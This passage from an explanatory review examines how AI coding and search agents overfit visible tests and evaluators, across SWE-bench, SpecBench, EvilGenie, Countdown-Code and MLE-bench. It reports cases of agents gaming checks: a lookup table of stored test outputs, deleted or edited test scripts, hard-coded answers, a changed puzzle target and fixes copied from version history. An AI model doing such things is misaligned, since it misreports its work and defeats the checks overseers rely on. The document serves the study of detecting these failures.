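The overall rates rose only slightly because revision added few patches. Of the 22 patches that Claude revised until they passed the visible tests, 14 (64%) failed the hidden tests. This rate exaggerates the harm from revision because the first attempt had failed on these tasks, which were probably harder than the rest. Revision also broke two patches that had been correct, and it solved only five more tasks in total.

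One of these tasks concerned a web page that displayed stored data in Python's notation instead of JSON, a standard data format. The generated test checked one ordinary value. Claude's revised patch passed it by converting values to JSON, but displayed an empty placeholder whenever the conversion failed. The hidden tests included a value with no valid JSON form, which the page still had to display.

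When Ahmed and colleagues told the models only whether the test had passed, 8 of Claude's 14 successful revisions and 11 of GPT-4o's 16 still failed the hidden tests. These numbers are too small to show whether the restriction reduced overfitting. When they instead gave the models the hidden tests for the reported problem, 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's still broke something else in the project.

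Both models are now old. A patch can fail the hidden tests because the generated test was wrong, and Ahmed and colleagues did not separate faulty patches from faulty tests.

SWE-bench's hidden tests are incomplete because they come only from the test files that developers changed as part of their fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's full test suite on 877 patches that had passed the hidden tests, drawn from three repair systems, and 68 of them (7.8%) failed. They then had a language model write tests to reveal where each patch behaved differently from the human-written fix, and found differences in 260 patches (29.6%).

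A patch can produce a different result and still be correct. When Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand, they judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. The share of incorrect patches among the 877 is therefore uncertain, although the extra tests clearly found faults that the benchmark had missed.

SWE-ABS, another attempt to strengthen the benchmark, rejected about 20% of the submissions that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041). Wu and colleagues note that its developers first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks, because those tests required details specific to the human-written fix.

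Researchers in program repair usually report both how many patches pass the tests and how many are correct. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) observes that AI researchers often report only how many pass, which would hide all the patches that pass the tests but are incorrect.

### Programs that run fast only on the search's settings

Gallego measured how often speedups failed to transfer in his 22 graphics-chip tasks. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) completed a total of 65 runs. In 53 of them, the final program was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the search's settings. He counted a speedup as transferring if the final program was also correct and at least 5% faster on the task's held-out setting.

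Sixteen of the 53 wins (30%) did not transfer. The failure rate was similar in the two benchmarks, at 9 of 32 wins on cryptographic tasks and 7 of 21 on scientific tasks. Two of the 16 programs gave wrong answers on the held-out setting, ten were slower than the starting program, and four ran at about the same speed. Gallego attributes two of those four to hardware limits, not overfitting. Each model produced at least four of the failures.

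The other 37 wins transferred, although four of the programs contained special code for a held-out setting that the task description had disclosed. Many of the rest were large, real improvements. For example, one of Opus's programs ran 2.70 times as fast as the starting program on the search's settings and 2.71 times as fast on the held-out one. It read all the relevant constants from its input, so it did not depend on the search's particular values.

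The failures arose in several ways. In one cryptographic task, the program has to multiply values from several tables. Every search setting had two tables, and in the fourth round Opus added a special branch for that case, which used three multiplications for each pair of entries. Any other number of tables went through a general loop that Opus had not optimised. The program ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting program on the search settings, but 0.90 times as fast on the held-out setting, which had three tables and a different number system. The task description forbade hard-coding values such as the number of tables. Opus's program complied by reading that number at run time and then choosing a branch.

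In another task, the program must handle two number systems, but the search's settings used only one. Gemini wrote code for both. In the code for the unused system, a constant of about nine billion, used to replace a slow division, was off by 5. No search test ran that code, so the program won with a 36.5-fold speedup and then gave wrong answers on the held-out setting. GPT-5.5's program for the same task used the correct constant. It ran 46.0 times as fast as the starting program on the search's settings and 27.2 times as fast on the held-out one.

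A program can also slow down on a held-out setting without containing code written for particular settings. Opus rewrote a shared multiplication routine to look up partial results in a small table, which made the program 2.10 times as fast on the search's settings. Each of the chip's parallel threads needed three copies of the routine in those settings. The held-out setting used a more complex kind of multiplication that needed 15 copies, too many to fit in the chip's fastest storage, and the program ran at 0.34 times the starting speed. Its answers were still correct, and the code had no suspicious branches for a reviewer to find. Opus never mentioned the more complex multiplication in its reasoning over the ten rounds.

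After the searches ended, Gallego also scored earlier incumbents on the held-out settings, which can show when overfitting began. In the three runs he plotted, the search score and the held-out score moved together at first. After a specialised program became the incumbent, the search score kept rising, but on the held-out settings the incumbent was slower than the starting program or gave wrong answers.

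If the 53 wins were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 30% figure would run from about 20% to 44%. The true uncertainty is larger because several wins came from the same task. All the runs used Apple M1 Pro chips, and each task had only one held-out setting. Gallego ran each model once per task, for 10 to 15 rounds.

He later repeated three of Opus's runs. In the task with several tables, the new winner was 5.3 times as fast on the search's settings and 0.89 times as fast on the held-out one, almost the same loss as before, but it had specialised in the number system instead of the number of tables. In the multiplication task, none of the ten new programs beat the starting program, so the drop from 2.10 to 0.34 did not recur. The third run again produced a program that transferred fully. Whether a search finds a shortcut, and which one, therefore depends partly on chance.

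### Large programs built from a specification

The tasks so far involve small programs or small changes to existing ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can write whole systems. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents receive a written specification and a visible suite that tests each feature separately. The held-out suite tests the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The researchers' reference program passes both suites.

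They measured the gap between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}.$$

One agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. Its code for each operation worked on its own, but the grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table.

In the most extreme case, the coding agent Codex was writing a compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own program then looked up each test program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search selected the table because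 its visible score was higher.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Much more often, a program's features worked separately but not together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but much of it reflects incomplete software rather than attempts to cheat.

The worst gaps were much larger on tasks with more code. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. According to the study's summary, the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The analysis itself gives about 27 points, and this applies to the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, not to a typical run. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$).

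The number of visible tests did not increase with code size. Tasks under 10,000 lines had 53 visible tests on average, and tasks over 25,000 lines had 54. The JSON reader had 45 tests for 1,500 lines, and the operating system had 36 for 110,000 lines. Larger tasks may therefore have had larger gaps partly because their visible tests covered less of the program, but the study does not separate this effect from that of size.

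Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, but models with lower scores on a general knowledge test passed fewer of the held-out ones. Even the strongest models had a gap between their visible and held-out scores. Claude Code, a coding agent that ran Claude Opus 4.6 in this study, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points in the comparison of search methods. That is large for one of the stronger models, so general ability is at best a rough guide to how large the gap will be.

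The study compared three search methods for directing the agents. AIDE builds a tree of programs and extends the most promising one, Linear revises a single program and returns the last version, and Karpathy's Autoresearch keeps the best-scoring version so far. No method was consistently better. With Codex, AIDE produced the best held-out scores and Autoresearch had the largest gap. With OpenCode, an open-source agent that ran several other models, AIDE had the largest gap. The choice of method made little difference for Claude Code.

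Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. The average gap over the middle half of runs stayed above zero throughout the search for all three methods. It increased late in the search for Codex and Claude Code, and was steadier for Autoresearch. The gap at the 90th percentile also often increased.

An earlier study by the same group, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, found a stronger effect of search length. Agents tried to speed up 43 routines for graphics chips. The search measured the speed of each routine alone, while the held-out test measured how fast a whole model trained with it. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Some of the held-out failures may not be overfitting. If a routine takes 1% of training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only 0.5%, which ordinary timing noise could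 hide.

Adding combined-feature tests to the visible suite had mixed results. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task it rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. Richer tests seem to help when an agent can build what they require but would otherwise have no reason to. Some combinations may have been too difficult for the agents.

Human supervision did not eliminate the gap either. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program, under continuous human supervision, using a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the collection did not test for. Half of the 299 held-out tests came from that same collection, which the compiler passes in full, so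 its pass rate on the other 149 was about two-thirds.

Zhao and colleagues work at Weco AI, a company that builds such agents, and three of the four helped create AIDE. Their results do not favour AIDE, which selected the lookup table over the real compiler. The held-out suites are also finite, so a program with no gap may still have faults that neither suite tests.

### Letting the search read the evaluator

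These studies compare a program's scores on different tests. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead varied what the search agents could read. The task was to write a program that filters noise out of signals. In the exposed condition, the agents could read the evaluator's code, including the scoring rule and the fixed test signals. In the protected condition, they received a task description and each program's results, but could not read the evaluator's code.

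The experiment used CORAL with one agent, CORAL with four agents, and EvoTrias, the researchers' own system. Each of these search systems ran three times in each condition, for a total of 18 runs. Ai and colleagues then scored the programs on the original signals, on new signals of the same kinds, and on signals with new signal and noise distributions. The table shows how much higher the average score was when the evaluator was exposed.

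| System | Original signals | New signals, same kinds | New distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | +0.129 | +0.104 | +0.066 |
| CORAL, four agents | +0.081 | +0.040 | −0.020 |
| EvoTrias | +0.070 | +0.013 | −0.020 |
| Average | +0.093 | +0.052 | +0.009 |

Reading the evaluator raised the original score by 0.093 on average but raised the score on new distributions by only 0.009. More than half of the original gain remained on new signals of the same kinds, so a held-out suite made only of such signals would have missed much of the overfitting.

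The average of 0.009 also combines a gain of 0.066 for one system with losses for the other two. The gain may be due to chance. Elsewhere in the study, single-agent CORAL's scores on this task had a standard deviation of 0.059 across three runs. With that much variation in both conditions, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.05, roughly three-quarters of the gain.

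Exposure also gave the agents both the scoring rule, which could help them write a better filter, and the test signals, which could help them fit those particular signals. The experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Ai and colleagues also have a stake in the result, because a protected evaluator is one of EvoTrias's main features.

On a second task, packing 26 circles into a square, exposing the evaluator changed the score by less than 1%. In this task, the evaluator scores the one arrangement the user wants, so a program that fits the test also solves the task.

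## What does a gap between visible and held-out scores prove?

A gap between visible and held-out scores proves only that a candidate does worse on the held-out tests. Overfitting can cause this, but so can an ordinary bug, an unfair test, a noisy measurement or a held-out case that leaves no room for improvement. A candidate with no gap isn't necessarily sound either, because some shortcuts work on both sets of tests.

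### Gaps without overfitting

Two of the 16 failures behind Gallego's 30% figure came from hardware limits. In one, Opus sped up a simulation of sound waves on a three-dimensional grid. Its program ran 1.26 times as fast as the starting program on the settings used in the search, because of a gain on the smallest grid. On the held-out grid, the starting program already reached 97% of the hardware's maximum speed. No program could have run more than $1/0.97 \approx 1.03$ times as fast there, so Opus's program could not have shown the 5% improvement that Gallego required.

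The other case was Gemini's program for the number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses whole numbers. It ran 1.40 times as fast as the starting program on the search's settings, mainly because it did the arithmetic faster on small inputs. The held-out input was so large that the chip's memory speed limited every program, and all three models' programs ran only about 1.01 times as fast as the starting one. An evaluator can avoid such false alarms by checking, before the search, how close the starting program comes to the hardware's maximum on each held-out test.

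Noise can also hide a real improvement. Gallego timed the unchanged starting programs of four tasks eight times each. The score varied by less than 1% between measurements for three of them, but by about 10% for the number-theoretic transform, because each run on the settings used in the search took a millisecond or less. If held-out timings were that noisy, a program that was truly 10% faster would miss the 5% threshold more than a third of the time. Small test suites cause a similar problem. SpecBench's database task has 11 held-out tests, so a single failure lowers the score by nine percentage points.

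A sound program can fail a test because the test itself is wrong. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark of cheating by coding agents, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) found nine ambiguous problems among 154 from programming contests. In some, the tests accepted only one of several valid answers, so a program that gave a different one could fail. In others, a test case broke the problem's own rules.

### When does a gap mean cheating?

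Researchers disagree about whether to call a gap reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the evaluator instead of doing the task. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, argue that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not enough evidence, because ordinary mistakes have the same result. They count as reward hacking a program that returned 6 for the first visible test, 14 for the second and 0 for every other input. They do not count another program from the same model, which calculated how long a game character stays poisoned. It mishandled overlapping attacks, but none of the three visible tests included any.

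Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap in SpecBench. They reason that a program that met the specification would have no gap, because the specification requires every combination of features in the held-out tests and their reference program passes both suites. This answers the objection that the held-out tests are unfair, but it does not rule out honest mistakes. The poison program also broke a clear specification. Zhao and colleagues themselves say the agent was not deliberately cheating in the case of the database with a 65-point gap.

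A gap can come partly from differences between the visible and held-out suites. Claude's C Compiler scored 14.5 points higher on SpecBench's visible tests than on its held-out ones, even though the compiler's developers never used the visible tests. Incomplete testing during development also contributed to that gap. The median gap for AIDE's agents on the same task was 55 points, but some of those agents had no gap because their compilers didn't work.

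SpecBench's gap is useful for judging how far a visible score overstates a program's quality, but it is a poor measure of how often agents cheat. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* likewise distinguishes SpecBench's comparison of test outcomes (2026) from direct observation of cheating. The finding that weaker models have larger gaps therefore doesn't necessarily mean they cheat more. By Zhao and colleagues' classification, they more often write features that work separately but not together.

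A gap does prove cheating if no honest mistake could pass the visible test. Khalifa and colleagues' main experiment meets this condition. A language model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file with its answer and the file that checks it. The original check accepts only correct answers, so a wrong answer can pass only if the model changes the check or the problem. One model, asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

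This exact measure let them trace where cheating came from. They trained models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% cheated, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the check. One seven-billion-parameter model cheated on 96% of problems after this training, although it had not learned to cheat when trained with reinforcement learning alone. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before training, cheating stayed near zero.

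They then tested the models on ordinary programming problems with up to three visible tests each. Programs with honest mistakes could pass these, so the researchers stopped relying on the gap and used a language model to check for copied test values and constant answers. Its agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

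### Shortcuts that pass the held-out tests

Gabor and colleagues designed EvilGenie to make cheating easy. For each problem, an agent received a folder with the problem statement, a solution template, the visible tests and the script that runs them, and it could edit every file. The researchers withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. They compared this defence with two others, a language model that judged each program and a check for changes to the test files. People then reviewed the suspicious cases.

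The agents, all now old, were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table combines their results on the 145 unambiguous problems. A rule of thumb here is a program that works for many inputs without solving the problem, such as one that returns 0 for every large input.

| What the agent did | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed visible tests |
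|---|---|---|---|
| Made an honest attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Hard-coded answers or edited the tests | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Used a rule of thumb | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Deleted the testing script | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Nine programs passed the visible tests but failed held-out ones. Four of them were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed a special case. Each of these four failed only one held-out test.

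The held-out tests also missed three of the six rules of thumb that had passed the visible tests. The held-out tests were a random sample of each problem's original tests, so they had the same gaps in coverage. On the nine ambiguous problems, each agent had one solution that counted as reward hacking but passed every test.

The language model judges did better. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known cheating among the 290 programs by Codex and Claude. On the ambiguous problems, it raised two false alarms and missed two cases of cheating. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test, which the judge could not see. Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added little, and used only a judge and the file check for later models.

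That conclusion may not extend to larger programs. Contest programs are short, and Gabor and colleagues note that in another study, judges did much worse on SWE-bench's larger projects. People also reviewed few of the programs that no method had flagged, so any cheating that all the methods missed counted as honest.

The check for changed files flagged only Gemini, which edited the testing script once and deleted it in several other runs. Its programs were correct in every case, so held-out tests had nothing to detect. Whether such an edit counts as cheating depends on the definition. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to the test files as cheating, even if the final answer is correct. This definition suits a rule about how agents should behave, but it doesn't measure whether their programs work.

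A faulty scoring rule can hide much larger failures. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary search methods 40 times each on a task from database research. The program must order 100 transactions to minimise the total time $t$, and its score is $10^6/(1+t)$. The evaluator checked the schedule for repeated transactions but not for missing ones.

| Search method | Transactions scheduled by its best program | Total time | Score |
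|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | about 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |

AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each of three workloads and dropped the other 99. The evaluator accepted it as valid and gave it more than four times the score of any earlier result. EvoX came last, although its best program was the only one of the three that scheduled every transaction.

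New workloads would not have exposed this flaw. The evaluator already drew workloads at random, and a program that schedules only one transaction finishes early on any of them. As with the empty-list repair, the visible and held-out scores would agree because the same faulty rule would produce both. A held-out suite therefore needs its own check of what a correct answer must contain, which here means counting the scheduled transactions. A perturbed test would also expose the flaw, because adding a transaction to the workload should add one to the schedule.

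A small experiment could easily have missed the flaw, because only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the one-transaction program. With three runs, the chance of finding it would have been about 15%.

An agent can also pass held-out tests by copying a correct answer. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, agents often found the developers' fix in the project's version history. Claude Fable 5 had at least one confirmed case of reward hacking on 36 of the 49 tasks compared, the newer Fable 5.1 on 4 of 36, and GPT-6 Astra on none of 96. Differences in what the agents could access may explain part of the improvement.

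A copied fix works as well as the original, so a user who only needs that bug fixed loses nothing. But the score is a misleading prediction of how the agent will do on bugs nobody has fixed yet. A record of the agent's actions can reveal the copying, while more tests of the same fix cannot.

### Finding the cause

Reading the winning program is an easy first step. Gallego found that a simple text search for branches that test configuration values would flag every program that used such branches to game his benchmarks. The search would miss shortcuts without these branches, including the multiplication routine that slowed down when the chip ran out of fast storage.

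Suspicious code may also be harmless because it never runs, and a program may fail a stricter evaluator for reasons unrelated to cheating. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) therefore confirms a case only if the program contains a known cheating method, passes the ordinary evaluator and fails a stricter one. Requiring both the code and the failure reduces false alarms, but misses any method that the researchers did not think to look for.

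Scores on individual tests can show where an improvement came from. Opus's program for the Ising model, a simulation of magnetism, ran 1.13 times as fast as the starting program, averaged over the three grid sizes used in the search. The whole improvement came from the smallest grid, where the program must have run about 1.57 times as fast. On the two larger grids it ran at 0.96 times the starting speed. The held-out grid was between those two in size, and the program was slower there too, at 0.94 times the starting speed. Anyone who had checked the search's score for each grid, rather than only the average, would have had warning of this slowdown.

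If a held-out test changes several things, the evaluator can change each one separately after the search. Gallego did this for the repeated run of the task with several tables. With the number system used in the search, the new winner was 3.7 to 11 times as fast as the starting program. With the held-out number system, it was 0.85 to 1.17 times as fast, so the number system explained the loss.

Gallego then classified the causes. A language model, Claude Fable 5, examined each case separately, with access to every program, prompt, response and score from the run. It applied the first matching description from this list:

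1. The program is tuned to the search's particular settings and neglects others.
2. It gives wrong answers in code that the search never ran.
3. It contains code for a held-out setting that the task description disclosed.
4. Its method suits the sizes or data in the search's tests, without identifying particular settings.
5. The cause is harmless, such as a hardware limit or noise.

The grading model had to cite specific code or measurements for every classification. Software checked the citations against the files, and humans then reviewed the classifications. These checks mattered because the grading model was from the same family as Opus, whose programs it was grading.

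A second language model graded 21 cases without seeing the first model's grades. The two models agreed on 15, with a kappa of 0.62. On the simpler question of whether a program had gamed the tests or failed for a harmless reason, they agreed on 18. This is moderate reliability on a small sample, and two language models can make the same mistakes. People also find such judgements difficult. In Luo and colleagues' study, two of the researchers independently sorted 39 successful runs into legitimate passes, reward hacking and other undeserved passes. They agreed on 31, with a kappa of 0.54.

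Of the 16 failures behind the 30% figure, nine were tuned to particular settings, two gave wrong answers, three used a method that suited only the search's tests, and two were harmless. Excluding the harmless cases lowers the rate to 14 of 53, or 26%. Adding the four programs that passed because they contained code for a disclosed setting raises it to 34%. The second grader attributed two of Opus's small slowdowns to noise, including the one on the Ising model. Gallego still counted them as overfitting because the programs were consistently slower on large grids. If the second grader was right, the 26% falls to 23%.

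## Does a hidden test set stay reliable when it is used repeatedly?

A hidden test set can often guide hundreds of rounds of search with little harm if it is large and the search cannot read it. Theory alone would not predict this, because the majority-vote attack on leaderboards could use 1,000 submissions to gain about 7 percentage points of accuracy on 10,000 yes-or-no labels without any real ability to predict them. Machine learning researchers have tuned models against the same few test sets for years, and could have inflated their scores as much by accident.

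### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. The test images are public, but researchers normally use them only to score models, so the main risk is repeated tuning against the same images. To measure how much this had inflated the scores, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each collection in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

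They took new images from the original sources, a larger image collection for CIFAR-10 and the photo-sharing site Flickr for ImageNet. They also repeated the original labelling procedures. Two of the researchers replaced CIFAR-10's student labellers, and paid online workers labelled the ImageNet photographs. The new sets contained 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model did worse on them than on the original tests, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table gives some examples.

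| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

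Recht and colleagues divide the change in a model's error into three parts. Let $S$ be the original test set, $D$ the distribution it came from, and $S'$ and $D'$ the new versions of each. If $L$ is the model's error, then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The difference in accuracy between the original and new test images has three parts: the effect of tuning to the original images, any difference in difficulty between the two distributions, and luck in drawing the new images. With 10,000 images, luck should change the accuracy by no more than about one percentage point.

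To separate the first two parts, the researchers compared models from different years. Models with higher original scores lost less accuracy on the new test sets. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the rankings hardly changed. If tuning had inflated the scores, later models should have lost the most, because they built on more years of tuning.

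This argument depends partly on how one measures the loss. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of the much older random-features method less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. But harder images would produce the same pattern. If image difficulty follows a normal distribution, and a model classifies an image correctly whenever its skill exceeds the difficulty, then making every image harder by 0.45 standard deviations would account for both changes. For each of the seven CIFAR-10 models in the paper's main results, the shift that fits is between 0.42 and 0.47 standard deviations.

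Recht and colleagues recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their new images. Slightly harder photographs therefore explain the drop in accuracy on the new images better than tuning to the old test set does, although the comparison could miss inflation that affected every model equally. The old test sets still ranked models correctly but overstated how well every model would do on new photographs.

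### Public and final rankings on Kaggle

A rebuilt test set always differs somewhat from the original. Kaggle competitions avoid this problem by splitting a single test set in two. The public leaderboard uses one part throughout the competition, as a hidden search set. The organisers use the other part only once, for the final ranking, so it serves as a held-out suite.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings in more than 100 competitions. They found "little evidence of substantial overfitting", which they called somewhat surprising. The result held across different types of data, scoring rules and models.

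Bertran and colleagues cite two explanations for such results. The first, by Mania and colleagues (2019), is that competing models make similar predictions. If two models are both right or both wrong on 98% of 10,000 images, the difference between their accuracies has a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.42 for two models that are each 90% accurate and make independent mistakes. The second, by Feldman and colleagues (2019), is that a search gains less from exploiting repeated scores when there are more possible labels.

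### AI agents that choose the wrong solution

Automated search gave less reassuring results at first. In MLE-bench, AI agents enter past Kaggle competitions and win a medal if their solution would have ranked high enough among the human entries. An agent typically tries many solutions over a day and submits the one with the best validation score. In 2025 experiments with the AIRA-dojo system, validation scores kept rising during 24-hour runs, while test results levelled off and then fell slightly. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, some of whom had worked on AIRA-dojo, report that choosing the final solution by its test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points.

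That figure is an upper limit on what better selection could achieve, and overfitting may not account for all of it. Choosing by test score also benefits from luck in the test data. If a run produces two equally good solutions, each with an independent 40% chance of a medal, choosing by test score wins a medal 64% of the time instead of 40%, even if the validation scores are not inflated.

### Was the loss only noise?

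AIRA2, the successor to AIRA-dojo, fixes the data split in advance, hides the validation labels and scores every solution outside the agents' control. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested it on 30 competitions, then removed one component at a time. The table gives the average percentage of human entries that each version beat, with standard errors of about four points.

| Version | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
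|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Single-response models instead of interactive agents | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Independent solutions instead of evolution | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Agents score their own solutions | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Letting agents score their own solutions lowered performance by 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than memorisation of the data, caused the overfitting reported in earlier work.

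Their best evidence comes from comparing two ways of choosing AIRA2's final solution, one using the set that had guided the search and the other using a separate set that the search had never used. If the search had overfitted the first set, choosing with it should have given clearly worse test results. The difference was marginal, and test results kept improving over time with both methods. This is good evidence that AIRA2 did not overfit its fixed, hidden search set to any important degree.

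The experiment is weaker evidence about what caused the earlier loss. Agents that scored their own solutions could also see the validation labels, change the data split and write the scoring code, and any of these could have caused it. In one case, a bug in an agent's scoring code produced perfect scores regardless of the data split. To isolate the effect of changing splits, the researchers would need to test a version in which the splits change but the labels stay hidden.

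A search that keeps a solution because it got an easy split has overfitted to noise in its evaluation, even if no agent memorised anything. Noise and memorisation need different remedies, since a fixed split makes scores comparable while hidden labels prevent memorisation.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) later compared remedies separately. In its experiment, agents made independent attempts at 29 MLE-bench competitions, with 12 hours in total for each. The researchers then compared the solution with the best validation score to the one with the best test score. The numbers are again percentages of human entries beaten.

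| Validation method | Chosen solution | Best available solution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt designs its own | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict written guidelines | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Hidden labels on a fixed split | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| Shared starting program | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

The gap was smallest with the shared starting program, which included a validation method for later attempts to reuse, but this was because the best available solution was worse. The chosen solutions were about equally good under all four methods, given the wide confidence intervals. Hiding labels also left less data for training. Brilliantov and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from these results.

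Brilliantov and colleagues found a clearer difference between search methods. In 24-hour runs, the best solutions from independent attempts and from one long session both beat about 71% of human entries. However, the solution chosen by validation score beat 69.3% of entries in the long session and only 64.2% in the independent attempts. The independent attempts never received earlier validation scores, so they could not have adapted to them. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that scores were hard to compare across these attempts because each one designed its own validation split. This supports AIRA2's use of a consistent evaluation, but it provides little evidence about the value of hiding the labels.

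Even so, changing the split is not always harmful. Schneider and colleagues compared fixed splits with a new split for every configuration in hyperparameter searches, which look for the best settings of a learning algorithm. New splits slightly increased overfitting overall, but they reduced the odds of overfitting by 23% when the search used a single validation split and scored models by how well they ranked positive cases above negative ones. AIRA2's large improvement therefore probably did not come from fixed splits alone.

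### Can a short description reproduce the result?

Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation for the lack of overfitting. Successful machine learning strategies usually consist of a few familiar choices, such as a type of network and a learning rate, and these can capture little of what is peculiar to a validation set. If this explanation is right, a very short description of a strategy should be enough to reproduce its results.

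The experiment used separate copies of the language model Claude Opus as an explorer, a compressor and a reproducer. The explorer ran up to several hundred rounds of search, guided by validation scores. Each time its score improved, the compressor described the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). The reproducer then trained a new model using only this description, the training data and some starter code.

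The researchers then compared the two models on the validation data and scored the explorer's models on held-out data that no agent could use. The eight tasks included predicting income from census records, classifying images and training a small language model. One description for CIFAR-10 gave a standard network design, its layer sizes and a few training settings.

The explorer's validation and held-out scores stayed close on all eight tasks, so ordinary repeated scoring caused no visible overfitting. Reproducers with 32-token descriptions matched the explorer at 38 of 41 checkpoints where its validation score had improved. In a separate test, a language model with about 30 non-standard choices lost no performance when the compressor cut its description to 16 tokens. At eight tokens, performance collapsed because important settings no longer fitted in the description.

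However, the criterion for matching the explorer was lenient, since a reproducer could be up to 5% worse in relative terms. On SST-2, a collection of short texts labelled by sentiment, reproducers given no description reached 91.1% accuracy on held-out data. The explorer reached 94.3% in a related experiment, so reproducers would have met the criterion without a description. The same was true of the census task. The evidence is stronger for synthetic gene-expression data, where reproducers reached only 61.8% without a description, compared with about 75% for the explorer.

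The mathematical guarantee for these descriptions is also weak. For a description of at most $b$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$, and $N$ validation examples, the reproduced model's validation score is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{(b+1)\ln V + \ln(2/\beta)}{2N}}$$

of its true score, with probability at least $1-\beta$. For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, 5,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is about 20 percentage points. The formula treats every possible string of tokens as equally likely, although a compressor would write only a tiny fraction of them. The experimental results are therefore better evidence than the guarantee.

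### One bit was enough

The researchers next repeated the search but told the explorer only whether each model beat the best one so far. On all eight datasets, its held-out results were as good as those with full numerical scores, or slightly better. Each comparison used three runs with each kind of feedback. The useful choices apparently made a large enough difference that the explorer did not need exact scores.

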